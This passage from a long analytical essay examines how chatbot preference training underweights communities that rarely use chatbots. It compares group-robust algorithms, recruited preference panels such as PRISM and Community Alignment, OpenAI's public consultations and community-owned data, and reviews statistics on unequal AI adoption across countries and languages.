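| Personalized version, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| Personalized version, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

Variational Preference Learning, which infers hidden variables that describe people's tastes, raised average accuracy but nearly doubled the gap. The personalized version raised accuracy without widening the gap, unless the clusters were too small. With 50 clusters, which would average about 120 people each, the gap was more than twice that of the standard algorithm. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports 65.8% for the personalized version and 63.8% for the standard one on what appears to be the same four-option test.

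### Who decides what counts as a group

All methods that protect groups need someone to define the groups. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) observe that there is no universally accepted rule for dividing users. They used 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the people seeking help had rated the replies. They labelled a user part of the majority if more than 60% of that user's ratings were above three stars, and part of the minority otherwise. Minority users accounted for 18.6% of conversations.

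Their minority had somewhat different tastes. It gave high ratings to 44% of replies that dealt with feelings and 33% of those that offered questions, information or suggestions, compared with 94% and 91% for the majority. But the minority was defined by dissatisfaction, so it also includes harsh raters and people who happened to get poor replies. This definition would not identify a language community or a region.

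Clustering people by their choices works badly when each person supplies little data, though it seems to avoid the need for labels. If everyone in the opening example gave only one opinion, expectation-maximization could put those who chose the brief answer and those who chose the long answer in separate clusters. That would misplace 30% of the busy community and 20% of the quiet one. If each person gave ten opinions and the algorithm already knew the two communities' typical preferences, the errors would fall to about 5% and 3%. Quiet members take far longer to reach ten opinions, so clustering will make more mistakes about them.

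Clustering can also go wrong with more data. Gopinadh and colleagues measured how well their clusters matched the three simulated groups on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The clusters scored 0.44, even though the researchers had programmed the groups to differ and set the number of clusters to three. Real communities overlap more, and nobody knows how many clusters to look for.

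A partial answer is that the groups need not be exact. When Wang and colleagues replaced half the cluster labels with random ones, accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 74.3% and the gap grew from 11.3 to 12.0 points. But with three-quarters of the labels random, the gap grew to 18.7 points, wider than under the standard algorithm. They recommend letting users see which group the system has put them in, change it or opt out.

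Even with accurate labels, developers must choose how finely to divide people. A method that protects "Hindi speakers" as one group can improve their average result while a minority among them does worse. Dividing them by region, age and religion would reveal the problem, but each group would have less data, as in the test with 50 clusters.

### What the majority gives up

When two groups want incompatible things from the same model, improving it for one makes it worse for the other. In the opening example, pooled training with a small β produces a model that almost always writes briefly, while MaxMin with scores centred on zero produces one that writes briefly half the time. With MaxMin, each quiet member would get 5 answers a month of the length they prefer instead of 2, and each busy member would get 45 instead of 63. In total, 15,000 fewer answers a month would be the length their readers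 prefer.

Supporters of group weighting can accept this loss, while supporters of message weighting would consider it a large loss to the people who use the product most. Better algorithms can make the trade-off explicit, but they cannot settle the disagreement. Ramesh and colleagues warn that training for the worst case may lower average performance. They offer a setting for moving gradually between worst-case and average performance, but leave open how to choose its value.

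Both groups often gain in the experiments, partly because they want compatible things. A film review can be both positive and short, whereas a preference for brief answers conflicts with a preference for long ones. How the methods compare also depends on the measure of success. In the film-review test, SharedRep gave the majority a higher average score than MaxMin at every minority share. But at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, SharedRep's responses won less often than MaxMin's against those of a model trained on the true scores, judged by the majority's standards.

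In another test by Mukherjee and colleagues, the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and somewhat about helpfulness, while the minority, which supplied 1% of the 10,000 comparisons, cared only about helpfulness. Replacing MaxMin with SharedRep raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority already had the lower score under MaxMin, so SharedRep hurt the worse-served group, which it was meant to help.

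The trade-off largely disappears if the model can behave differently for each group. Ramesh and colleagues make this possible by putting the group's name in the prompt, but a product using this method must identify the user's group whenever it answers.

### Noise and missing preferences

Training for the worst-served group can amplify chance errors, because engineers have to identify that group from noisy measurements, and the smallest groups have the noisiest ones. Suppose a model serves 20 groups equally well, and each group's measured satisfaction has a standard error of 4 points, about what 100 opinions would give. On average, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 7.5 points too low by chance. Training would then concentrate on a group that only appeared to be doing badly.

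Giving a minority priority can harm both groups when the estimate of its preferences is poor. In the film-review test with MaxMin, both groups scored lowest when the minority share was 1%. The minority gained little from priority because its reward model was unreliable, and the majority did worse because training aimed at the wrong target. Sharing traits between groups reduces this problem. The algorithm that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so that training relies less on scores for kinds of response that the data barely cover.

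Most of these experiments used simulated groups, partly because real preference datasets record little disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that a version of PAL with only one prototype could outperform the best earlier model on a large set of people's choices between AI-generated images. They attribute this to annotators following strict guidelines and a few users supplying much of the data. To test PAL on clear disagreement, they had to create it by tinting images red for one group and blue for another. PAL then predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone shared the same tastes.

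Simulations let researchers vary a minority's share while keeping its tastes fixed, which is difficult with real communities. But the simulated groups usually differ in only one or two ways, and the researchers know what each group wants. The five-country test by Ramesh and colleagues comes closest to real communities, but it used survey answers about subjects such as politics and religion, not people's preferences between chatbot responses. The training data also used each country's most popular answer, so the test ignored disagreement within countries. None of these experiments involved training a chatbot for a low-usage community and then asking its members whether the chatbot had improved.

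No weighting rule can recover preferences that are missing from the data. If a group has supplied no comparisons, the factor N/N_g in Group Robust Preference Optimization is undefined, and PAL can only give a new user the average of earlier users. Preferences can also be missing within a group, because the members of a low-usage group who use chatbots may differ from those who don't, and giving their opinions more weight does not make them more representative. If most of the quiet community's messages came from students, counting each opinion nine times would teach the model what students want, while farmers or older people who never use the model would still have no influence.

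## The case for recruiting people instead of relying on usage

Advocates of recruitment argue that if people never open a chatbot, a company can learn what they want only by finding them and asking. Suppose the company in the opening example picked 400 of the 2,000 people at random and asked each of them once which answer they preferred. Its estimate of support for brevity would usually fall between 41% and 49%, close to the true 45%, no matter how seldom the quiet community used the chatbot. An estimate from deployment data would stay near 65% even if the company collected more of it.

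### PRISM and Community Alignment

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies. They sought at least 300 people each in Britain and the United States, in proportions that matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. They ran separate studies in 33 other countries, with quotas to keep any one region from dominating. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider.

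Kirk and colleagues then simulated a company that lets a sample of people choose one model for everybody. Samples of 10 or 20 people picked a poor model more often than samples of 100. All-male panels tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the United States, 100 white participants chose models that pleased the whole population slightly more on average than a representative sample of 100 did, but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others.

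Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and mostly not in English. A data-labelling firm hired the annotators, paid them $28 to $90 an hour and told them to follow their own opinions instead of a company rubric (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Born in 75 | Living in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
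| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |

Both datasets leave out many of the people whom recruitment is meant to reach. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and 84% had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. Meta asked its supplier for annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population, so even a perfect match would have under-represented the kinds of people who rarely use chatbots.

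The supplier also missed the target. Annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read their explanations. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 4% of annotators were 55 or older, 15% had no more than a secondary education and 69% were men. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

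Recruited annotators also contribute unequal amounts. The most prolific completed 249 conversations, while the median annotator completed 26. If an engineer pooled all the comparisons, the most active annotators would count for more, as heavy users do in usage data, though on a smaller scale.

### Disagreement within countries

Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues used the polling firm YouGov to survey 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, so they came closer to including people who rarely use chatbots. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. The answers differed mostly along two dimensions from the World Values Survey: from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to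 secular ones, and from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People within each country disagreed widely, but the five countries' overall distributions were much alike. On these requests, knowing a user's country would do little to help a chatbot predict what they want, and a separate version for each country would miss most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distributions were similar because the requests covered everyday subjects. PRISM's subjects were more contentious, and its model rankings varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But those regional groups were small, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from 100 people are noisy. Neither study tested whether training on one country's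 judgements changes a model's opinions.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 language models. The values in the models' English answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores. This limits what any panel can teach a model, because people can choose only among the answers they see. If both answers on a quiet member's screen are brief, her choice cannot show that she wanted a long one. Companies usually produce those answers by running a model several times on the same request. In sets of four made this way, an answer expressing traditional values appeared only 15% of the time.

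Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, using the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Traditional answers then appeared in 60% of sets. To see whether this helped training, they had GPT-4o choose the more traditional answer in each comparison and trained a small Llama model on its choices with DPO. In comparisons with the version before training, the model gave the more traditional answer 56% of the time when trained on PRISM's original answers and 81% of the time when trained on the more varied ones. This suggests that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but because GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment doesn't show whether real people would prefer the resulting model.

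### OpenAI's public consultations

OpenAI has used the opinions of people it recruited to revise the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects.

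OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the company's rules, the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system each proposed rule changes to remove these differences, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

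According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants supported allowing more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off a decision on erotica for adults. Participants influenced the wording of a rule but had no vote on it, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them. The 80% figure also depends on how one model interpreted ambiguous rules.

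In *CoVal*, a January 2026 follow-up, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues tried to record why people preferred one answer to another. They used criteria that the same panel had written and rated, such as whether an answer should cite evidence or stay neutral. They kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, then condensed them to at most four compatible ones per request. For a new test, they brought back 685 participants and added 297 people from 31 countries. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time.

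The condensing step tends to favour the panel's majority, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include Islamic context, and another wanted it to avoid religious commentary. The condensed list included neutrality, evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but not Islamic context. OpenAI released CoVal as a tool for studying disagreement, not as a revision of its rules. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in further public feedback of this kind.

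### Learning from a community's own writing

Some communities that supply few chatbot conversations write a great deal elsewhere. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, infer a community's norms from the posts its members keep, answer and share, so nobody has to label anything. A separate program, called an encoder, turns each post into a list of numbers, so that similar posts become nearby points. Given a new context, such as a question on a forum, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier contexts and looks at the replies that the community accepted there. It then scores a candidate reply *x* by how closely those accepted replies *x_j* surround it:

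score(x) = log [ (1/150) Σ K(x, x_j) ]

K is close to 1 when two replies are nearly the same and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. If members of the quiet community usually gave each other long answers on a forum, a long candidate reply would have more close neighbours and so a higher score. The method treats the higher-scoring of two candidates as the preferred one and trains the model on such pairs with DPO.

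Gerard and Volkova first tested the score on seven Reddit forums where users' votes showed which of two replies they preferred. It picked the preferred reply 57–72% of the time, depending on the forum, compared with 65–80% for a reward model trained on labelled preferences. The score was more accurate where voters agreed more strongly.

The only test outside English used 8.3 million posts from Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document a war or other conflict. Three commercial language models compared pairs of replies for relevance and for how authentic they sounded. They rated the density-trained model's replies above those of an off-the-shelf model 81% of the time, but above those of a model simply trained on the community's text only 55% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the community's text. Human experts checked a sample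 of the judgements, but members of the groups did not say which model they would rather use. Russian also has far more online text than most languages whose speakers rarely use chatbots.

The score measures how typical a reply is, so people who post most have the most influence on it, while silent readers and members who have left have none. It also reflects a community's prejudices and misinformation, and a coordinated campaign could distort it. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method across a whole platform. They recommend human supervision for communities that are small, polarized or changing quickly, which would include many of those for which usage data already works badly.

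In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) propose making online communities partners in aligning models. They argue that surveys and crowdwork remove preferences from the situations where they matter, record them only once even though people change their minds, and average them into something nobody wants. An online community already has a shared purpose and ways of settling arguments. Developers could start from material its members have produced, treat their debates as feedback, and follow how the group's views change as it uses a model.

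The position paper cites Dutch Wikipedia, where editors worked on models that judge the quality of articles. By the paper's definition, ChatGPT's users are not a community, because they share a product but no identity or norms. The paper reports no trial of its own, and its proposal applies only to people who have already formed a community online.

### How to combine the answers

Once a company knows what each person wants, it still has to choose one default. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare ways of doing so by their effect on each person's welfare. For a pair of possible responses, let α list how their features differ and let P be the probability that the model gives the first one. The model's impact ψ is the average over all such pairs of

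α × (P − ½)

The vector θ_n lists how much person *n* values each feature, and θ_n · ψ is the welfare that person gets from the model. A model that chose by coin toss would give everyone zero welfare, so a person with negative welfare would be better off with the coin toss.

The opening example has one feature, brevity, so θ is the brief answer's lead in points, which is 0.85 for busy members and −1.39 for quiet ones. The table shows the results of several rules when both communities are the same size and β is 1 for the two pooled rules.

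| Rule | Brief answers | Welfare, busy member | Welfare, quiet member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, by message | 65% | +0.13 | −0.21 |
| Pooled training, one judgement per person | 45% | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| Highest average welfare | 0% | −0.42 | +0.69 |
| Highest average, nobody below −0.1 | 38% | −0.10 | +0.16 |
| Highest average, nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows illustrate a result that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove. Pooled training has the same impact as answering each request by randomly picking one of the people who supplied judgements and copying that person's choice. Recruiters who collect one judgement per person therefore change the outcome without changing the algorithm.

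The last two rows set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Unlike the algorithms that train for the worst-served group, this approach protects people only up to a chosen level. In the example, it protects the busy community, because the quiet members' preferences are stronger and would otherwise determine the outcome.

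When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rules to 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, both pooled training and the highest-average rule left some people worse off than a coin toss would. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because of a few people with unusual preferences.

These calculations estimate how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. Suppose quiet members felt just as strongly but, being new to chatbots, chose less consistently, picking the long answer only 60% of the time. Their θ would shrink to −0.41, and the rule that maximizes average welfare would switch from always giving long answers to always giving short ones. People might also exaggerate if they knew how a company would use their answers. Choosing a person at random and following their wishes removes that incentive, but it can badly hurt a small group with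 strong preferences when most people lean slightly the other way.

The method also needs many judgements from each person, which recruited annotators can supply but a quiet member's ordinary use of a chatbot cannot.

### Cost, error and unrepresentative panels

Recruiting people adds an expense that collecting deployment data does not, but it can be modest. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500. A company would pay about the same to question 1,600 speakers of the small language in the earlier example, instead of waiting for 1.6 million messages to get as many reactions. But those rates apply to people who have already signed up with a platform. Where no platform has workers, the company also has to find people, translate its instructions and help them with the software. These costs are fixed, so the cost per person is highest for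 small groups.

Small samples also produce errors, as the PRISM simulations showed. A random sample of 100 people from the two communities would have a standard error of about 5 points. A company that wants to know what the population prefers would still do much better with that sample than with deployment data, which overstates support for brevity by 20 points however many messages the company collects. Sampling error becomes a serious problem when the company divides its sample, because 100 people split evenly among ten groups would provide only ten answers per group.

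A harder objection is that people may not want what they tell researchers they want. PRISM can partly test this because participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy in the survey and again when explaining their choices in conversation. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, although differences in the models and the task may explain some of the gap. Researchers can avoid abstract questions by recording choices between real answers, as both datasets do. But a paid participant may have no use for the answer, unlike a user who asks about a rash and needs it to be right. Paying people from low-usage groups to use a chatbot for their own tasks over several weeks would address more of this objection than a single session can.

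Critics can also point out that paid panels resemble the people who already use chatbots. Participants work online, tend to be well educated and often have to know English. The resemblance is partial, since only 7% of PRISM's participants reported using language models every day. But someone who has tried a chatbot once may still differ from someone who never would. The YouGov survey shows that a company can match a sample to the whole population, including by education and region. Doing the same for detailed feedback would mean dropping the English requirement and using tools that older people can manage.

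### Communities that own or withhold their data

Even with a representative sample, the company still controls the questions, the data and the model. Kirk and colleagues describe this kind of participation as thin, because the people who give feedback do not usually share in the profits. Gerard and Volkova warn that methods that make a community easier to model also make its data easier to exploit. They call for consultation and, where feasible, a way to opt out. Some communities go further and insist on owning the data or deciding whether anyone may model them.

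In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading te reo Māori, the Māori language. It collected some 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It has kept control of them under a licence that requires projects to respect Māori values and benefit Māori people, and has turned down outside companies that wanted the data. Karen Hao described Te Hiku Media's work in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022.

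The recordings were used to train speech recognition, but a community could put its preferences between chatbot answers under a similar licence. That control would let the community negotiate how a company uses the data, or refuse access. If it refuses, the company may go on serving it with a model trained on everyone else's judgements. Te Hiku could refuse partly because it had the skills to build a system itself. A community with no engineers and few speakers might have to choose between giving up control and going without a system trained on its data.

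## How unequal usage is, and whether the gaps are closing

The case for recruiting people is strongest if usage is very unequal and likely to stay that way. Companies rarely publish their deployment data, so researchers often study public collections of chats instead, and some train models on them. These collections contain a lot of English, but they are a poor guide to who uses chatbots.

### Public collections of chats

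For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) set up a free website where people could use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without an account if they agreed to share their chats. The LMSYS-Chat-1M collection comes from a website where people could try 25 models. The table shows each language's share of turns, where a turn is one message and its reply.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | 2023 |
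| Conversations | 1.04 million | 1 million |
| English | 53% | 78% |
| Chinese | 13% | 2% |
| Russian | 12% | 3% |
| Spanish | 3% | 2% |

Each site drew just over 200,000 users, counted by IP address, but English's share differed by 25 percentage points between them. The mix of languages seems to depend on who hears about a site and why they need it. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong at the time, so WildChat's free access would have been especially useful there. Based on IP addresses, those three places account for 30% of WildChat, compared with 22% for the United States.

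*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok had made public through shared links. The researchers found these links through the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025 and span 101 languages. English accounts for a clear majority, and Japanese comes second.

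Yan and colleagues argue that these chats are more natural than WildChat's, because people decided to share them only after the conversation ended. But few people publish their chats, and those who do choose which ones to share. The collection also depends on which links the archive saved. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations, and Claude for fewer than 1,000.

### How WildChat differs from ordinary use

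Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger version of WildChat with data from 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Most Copilot users were active on only a few days, so the researchers sampled about 250 people at each level of activity to include enough heavy users.

WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. A company that treated WildChat as typical would overestimate how much people want help with programming and creative writing.

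WildChat also contains many prompts that appear to come from computer programs, including large batches of identically worded requests to translate a text or list the names in it. These batches caused such large spikes late in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded all data after August 2024. A single program processing many French documents could raise French's share of the data even if the number of French-speaking users stayed the same.

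The comparison cannot show which languages WildChat over-represents, because the Copilot sample includes only people who used an English-language interface. It is also less reliable for individuals than for the whole collection, because Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each internet address as one person, and people change addresses and sometimes share them.

### Users and messages on ChatGPT

In June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages. Spanish ranked first among them on ChatGPT, but it makes up less than 3% of WildChat.

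These figures differ greatly from those for Copilot two years earlier. Daepp and Slaughter found that even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and that African languages were almost absent. They sampled up to 250 users from each country, so the large number of Americans on Copilot cannot explain the result. But the products differ as well as the dates, so comparing the figures does not show how fast Arabic use has grown.

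English is still heavily overrepresented among ChatGPT's users if just under half of them write mainly in it. Misra and colleagues put native English speakers at 5.1% of the world's population, although many more people speak English as a second language.

OpenAI's figure also counts users, not messages. If 55% of users wrote mainly in languages other than English but each English user sent twice as many messages, those other languages would supply only 38% of the messages. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started, so a community with many new users supplies less data per user than an established one.

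That shortfall may shrink as newcomers gain experience, but it may not disappear. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users' habits changed little over time, and that those who became heavy users had behaved differently from other users since their first conversations. OpenAI's figure leaves out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account.

OpenAI also reports that the number of users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with low scores for income, health and education. It measures this growth relative to each region's starting point in July 2023. If one region grew from 1 million users to 6 million and another from 50 million to 150 million, the first would have grown sixfold and the second threefold, but the gap between them would have widened from 49 million to 144 million.

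The smaller region's share of all users rose from 2% to 4%, which would give it slightly more influence in pooled training if each user supplied the same amount of data. Its sixfold growth would do more to relieve a shortage of data in its language.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) comes closer to measuring usage volume. It ranks countries by messages sent per person, using data up to September 2026. But a ranking does not show how far apart the countries are, and it could stay the same while the gaps doubled.

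### Claude use per person

Anthropic's index of Claude use divides each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In September 2025, the *Economic Index* put Singapore at 4.6, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as their counterpart in India.

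However, India is Claude's second-largest market, so the country as a whole is not a low-usage group. Speakers of some of its smaller languages may still supply very little data.

People in richer countries use Claude more. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had 0.7% higher use per person on average. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude five times as much per person.

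These gaps have not closed since. In data from August to November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. Anthropic's next report (2026) found that the gaps had widened slightly by February 2026, with the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, rising from 45% to 48%. This measure appears to add up each country's use per person regardless of its size, so those countries did not necessarily send 48% of the messages.

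School holidays could explain part of the change. Each sample covered about a week, and coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Coursework is most common in the lowest-income countries, so a holiday would reduce use there more than in rich countries.

Within the United States, differences in usage between states have been shrinking. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that states would reach roughly equal use per person within two to five years. After another three months of data, it changed this to five to nine years. The estimate depends on trends over a few months, so it could easily change again.

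### How much income explains

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, disputes Anthropic's conclusion that income explains differences in use between countries well. He divided countries into three equal groups by income and removed the Seychelles, whose extremely high usage score probably reflects people elsewhere routing their internet traffic through it. Among the remaining 37 middle-income countries, income explained only about 17% of the variation in use, and a 1% rise in income was associated with 0.44% more use, rather than 0.7%.

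The 17% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Countries within one income group have similar incomes, so income can be expected to explain less of the variation in usage among them, even if it explains much of the difference between rich and poor countries. The smaller effect of each extra 1% of income is stronger evidence, although 37 countries are too few to estimate it precisely. Education, internet quality and language may also help explain why some middle-income countries use Claude more than others.

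Low use of Claude may also mean that people prefer ChatGPT or a local product. Strauss makes this point in an accompanying essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), which also compares growth in Claude use between August and November 2025. Use grew by 26% in the typical high-income country, 22% in the typical low-income country and 14% in the typical middle-income one, so middle-income countries fell behind fastest.

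### Adoption of all AI products

Usage data from a single company miss people who use a rival product, a problem that data covering several companies avoid. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. To make these estimates, Microsoft adjusts data from its own software for internet access, population and the devices people own. The report divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South.

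| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Gap | 9.8 points | 10.6 points | 12.1 points |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The gap in adoption between the North and the South grew by almost 25%, but the ratio between their adoption rates barely changed. Microsoft says adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true of the percentage points gained in the latest quarter (2.8 in the North and 1.3 in the South). In relative terms, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, so neither measure shows the South catching up.

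In the same figures, the world average was 17.8%, which implies that about four-fifths of the working-age population lives in the South. Because of its large population, the South had roughly 70% of all AI users despite its lower rate of use, and that share hardly changed over the period. These people use many different products, so the South's share of any one company's users could be quite different.

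OpenAI's report of rapid growth in Africa and Asia is consistent with this. Its comparison covers only ChatGPT and begins in 2023, when few people in those regions used it, while Microsoft's begins in 2025.

Earlier figures showed a much larger gap for the poorest countries. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate by Liu and Wang, first published by the World Bank, that people in low-income countries made less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Visits depend on both how many people use a product and how often they use it, so they give a better indication than user counts of how much data a country supplies.

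The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (June 2026) reports unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites as a share of population. The average across countries in the Global Partnership on AI, which includes the OECD's members, rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Singapore, already the heaviest user, rose from 36% to 63%. Usage more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye, a faster relative increase than Singapore's.

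The OECD's measure leaves out AI features inside other products and may miss people who use only a phone app. Its estimates are less certain for small countries. Most of the countries it covers are fairly rich, so it shows more about differences among rich countries than about the gap between rich and poor ones.

### Whether language itself reduces adoption

A language barrier would matter for training even if every country were equally rich, because better internet access alone would not remove it. Misra and colleagues tested for this barrier most directly, using Microsoft's estimates for 147 countries. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language has little online text, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After they adjusted for income, infrastructure and age, the gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1.

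Less than a fifth of the original gap therefore remains for language to explain. The headline figure of about 20% comes from dividing this remaining gap by the actual rate of about 10%. Dividing it instead by the 12.1% rate that the model predicts without the language disadvantage gives 17%.

Even this smaller gap is uncertain. Four statistical methods gave estimates from 1.7 to 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence intervals for two of them include zero. Few countries with widely written languages resemble the other countries in income and infrastructure, so after weighting for these differences, the comparison group provided only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

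Misra and colleagues also sorted countries by language only roughly, using GPT-5 to pick out each country's dominant language from the CIA's *World Factbook*. Their list puts Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the countries with plenty of online text, presumably because French is an official language in both, though many people there speak other languages at home. Such mistakes would make the effect of language look smaller than it is, and the researchers found similar or larger gaps when they sorted countries in other ways.

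The adjustment also omits literacy and years of schooling, which could make the effect look too large. If people in the low-text countries have less schooling on average, some might not use a chatbot even if it worked perfectly in their language.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's estimates, shows how much internet access matters. In 15 countries where only 27% to 61% of people are online, an average of 23% of those online use AI, compared with 20% in other countries. In Zambia, 12% of the population uses AI, but 34% of those with internet access do.

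This suggests that many people in poorly connected countries start using AI once they can get online. But people already online there are probably richer, younger and better educated than their neighbours. Those who get online later may be less likely to use AI, and more of them may speak only a language that chatbots handle badly.

Twelve of the 15 economies where Microsoft found the fastest growth in AI use since the first half of 2025 are in Asia. The share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to better performance in local languages. For example, ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

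But new models improve in many ways at once, so the timing alone cannot show that language was the reason. Japan also introduced national AI policies during the period. Korean, Thai and Japanese already had a moderate or large amount of online text, so their experience may not tell us much about much smaller languages. Cambodia is a partial exception, because its share of AI users grew by 25% even though Misra and colleagues class it among the countries whose main language has little online text.

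### Who uses chatbots within a country

A country's users may not resemble the rest of its population. Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork was the most common use of Copilot for a majority of users in two-thirds of countries, and that schoolwork was more common in poorer countries and leisure in richer ones. Their sample excludes people with fewer than five conversations, so it describes regular users rather than everyone who has tried a chatbot.

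Anthropic found a similar pattern for Claude. Coursework was most common in the poorest countries, and personal use in rich ones. So if engineers gave every message from a poor country more weight, they might mostly amplify the preferences of its students.

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) examined which kinds of work people use Claude for. They matched conversations to occupations and ranked the occupations by pay in each country. On their index, 0 means neither high-paid nor low-paid occupations are over-represented, and a score near 1 means nearly all use falls in the best-paid ones. The United States scored 0.49, and Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5% of workers, scored 0.98.

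The index classifies tasks rather than users. It counts help with coursework as part of a teacher's job, so a student's homework can look like professional use. Since coursework is especially common in poor countries, some of the concentration that Fan and Nguyen found there may come from students. Either way, farmers and manual workers appear to supply little of the data.

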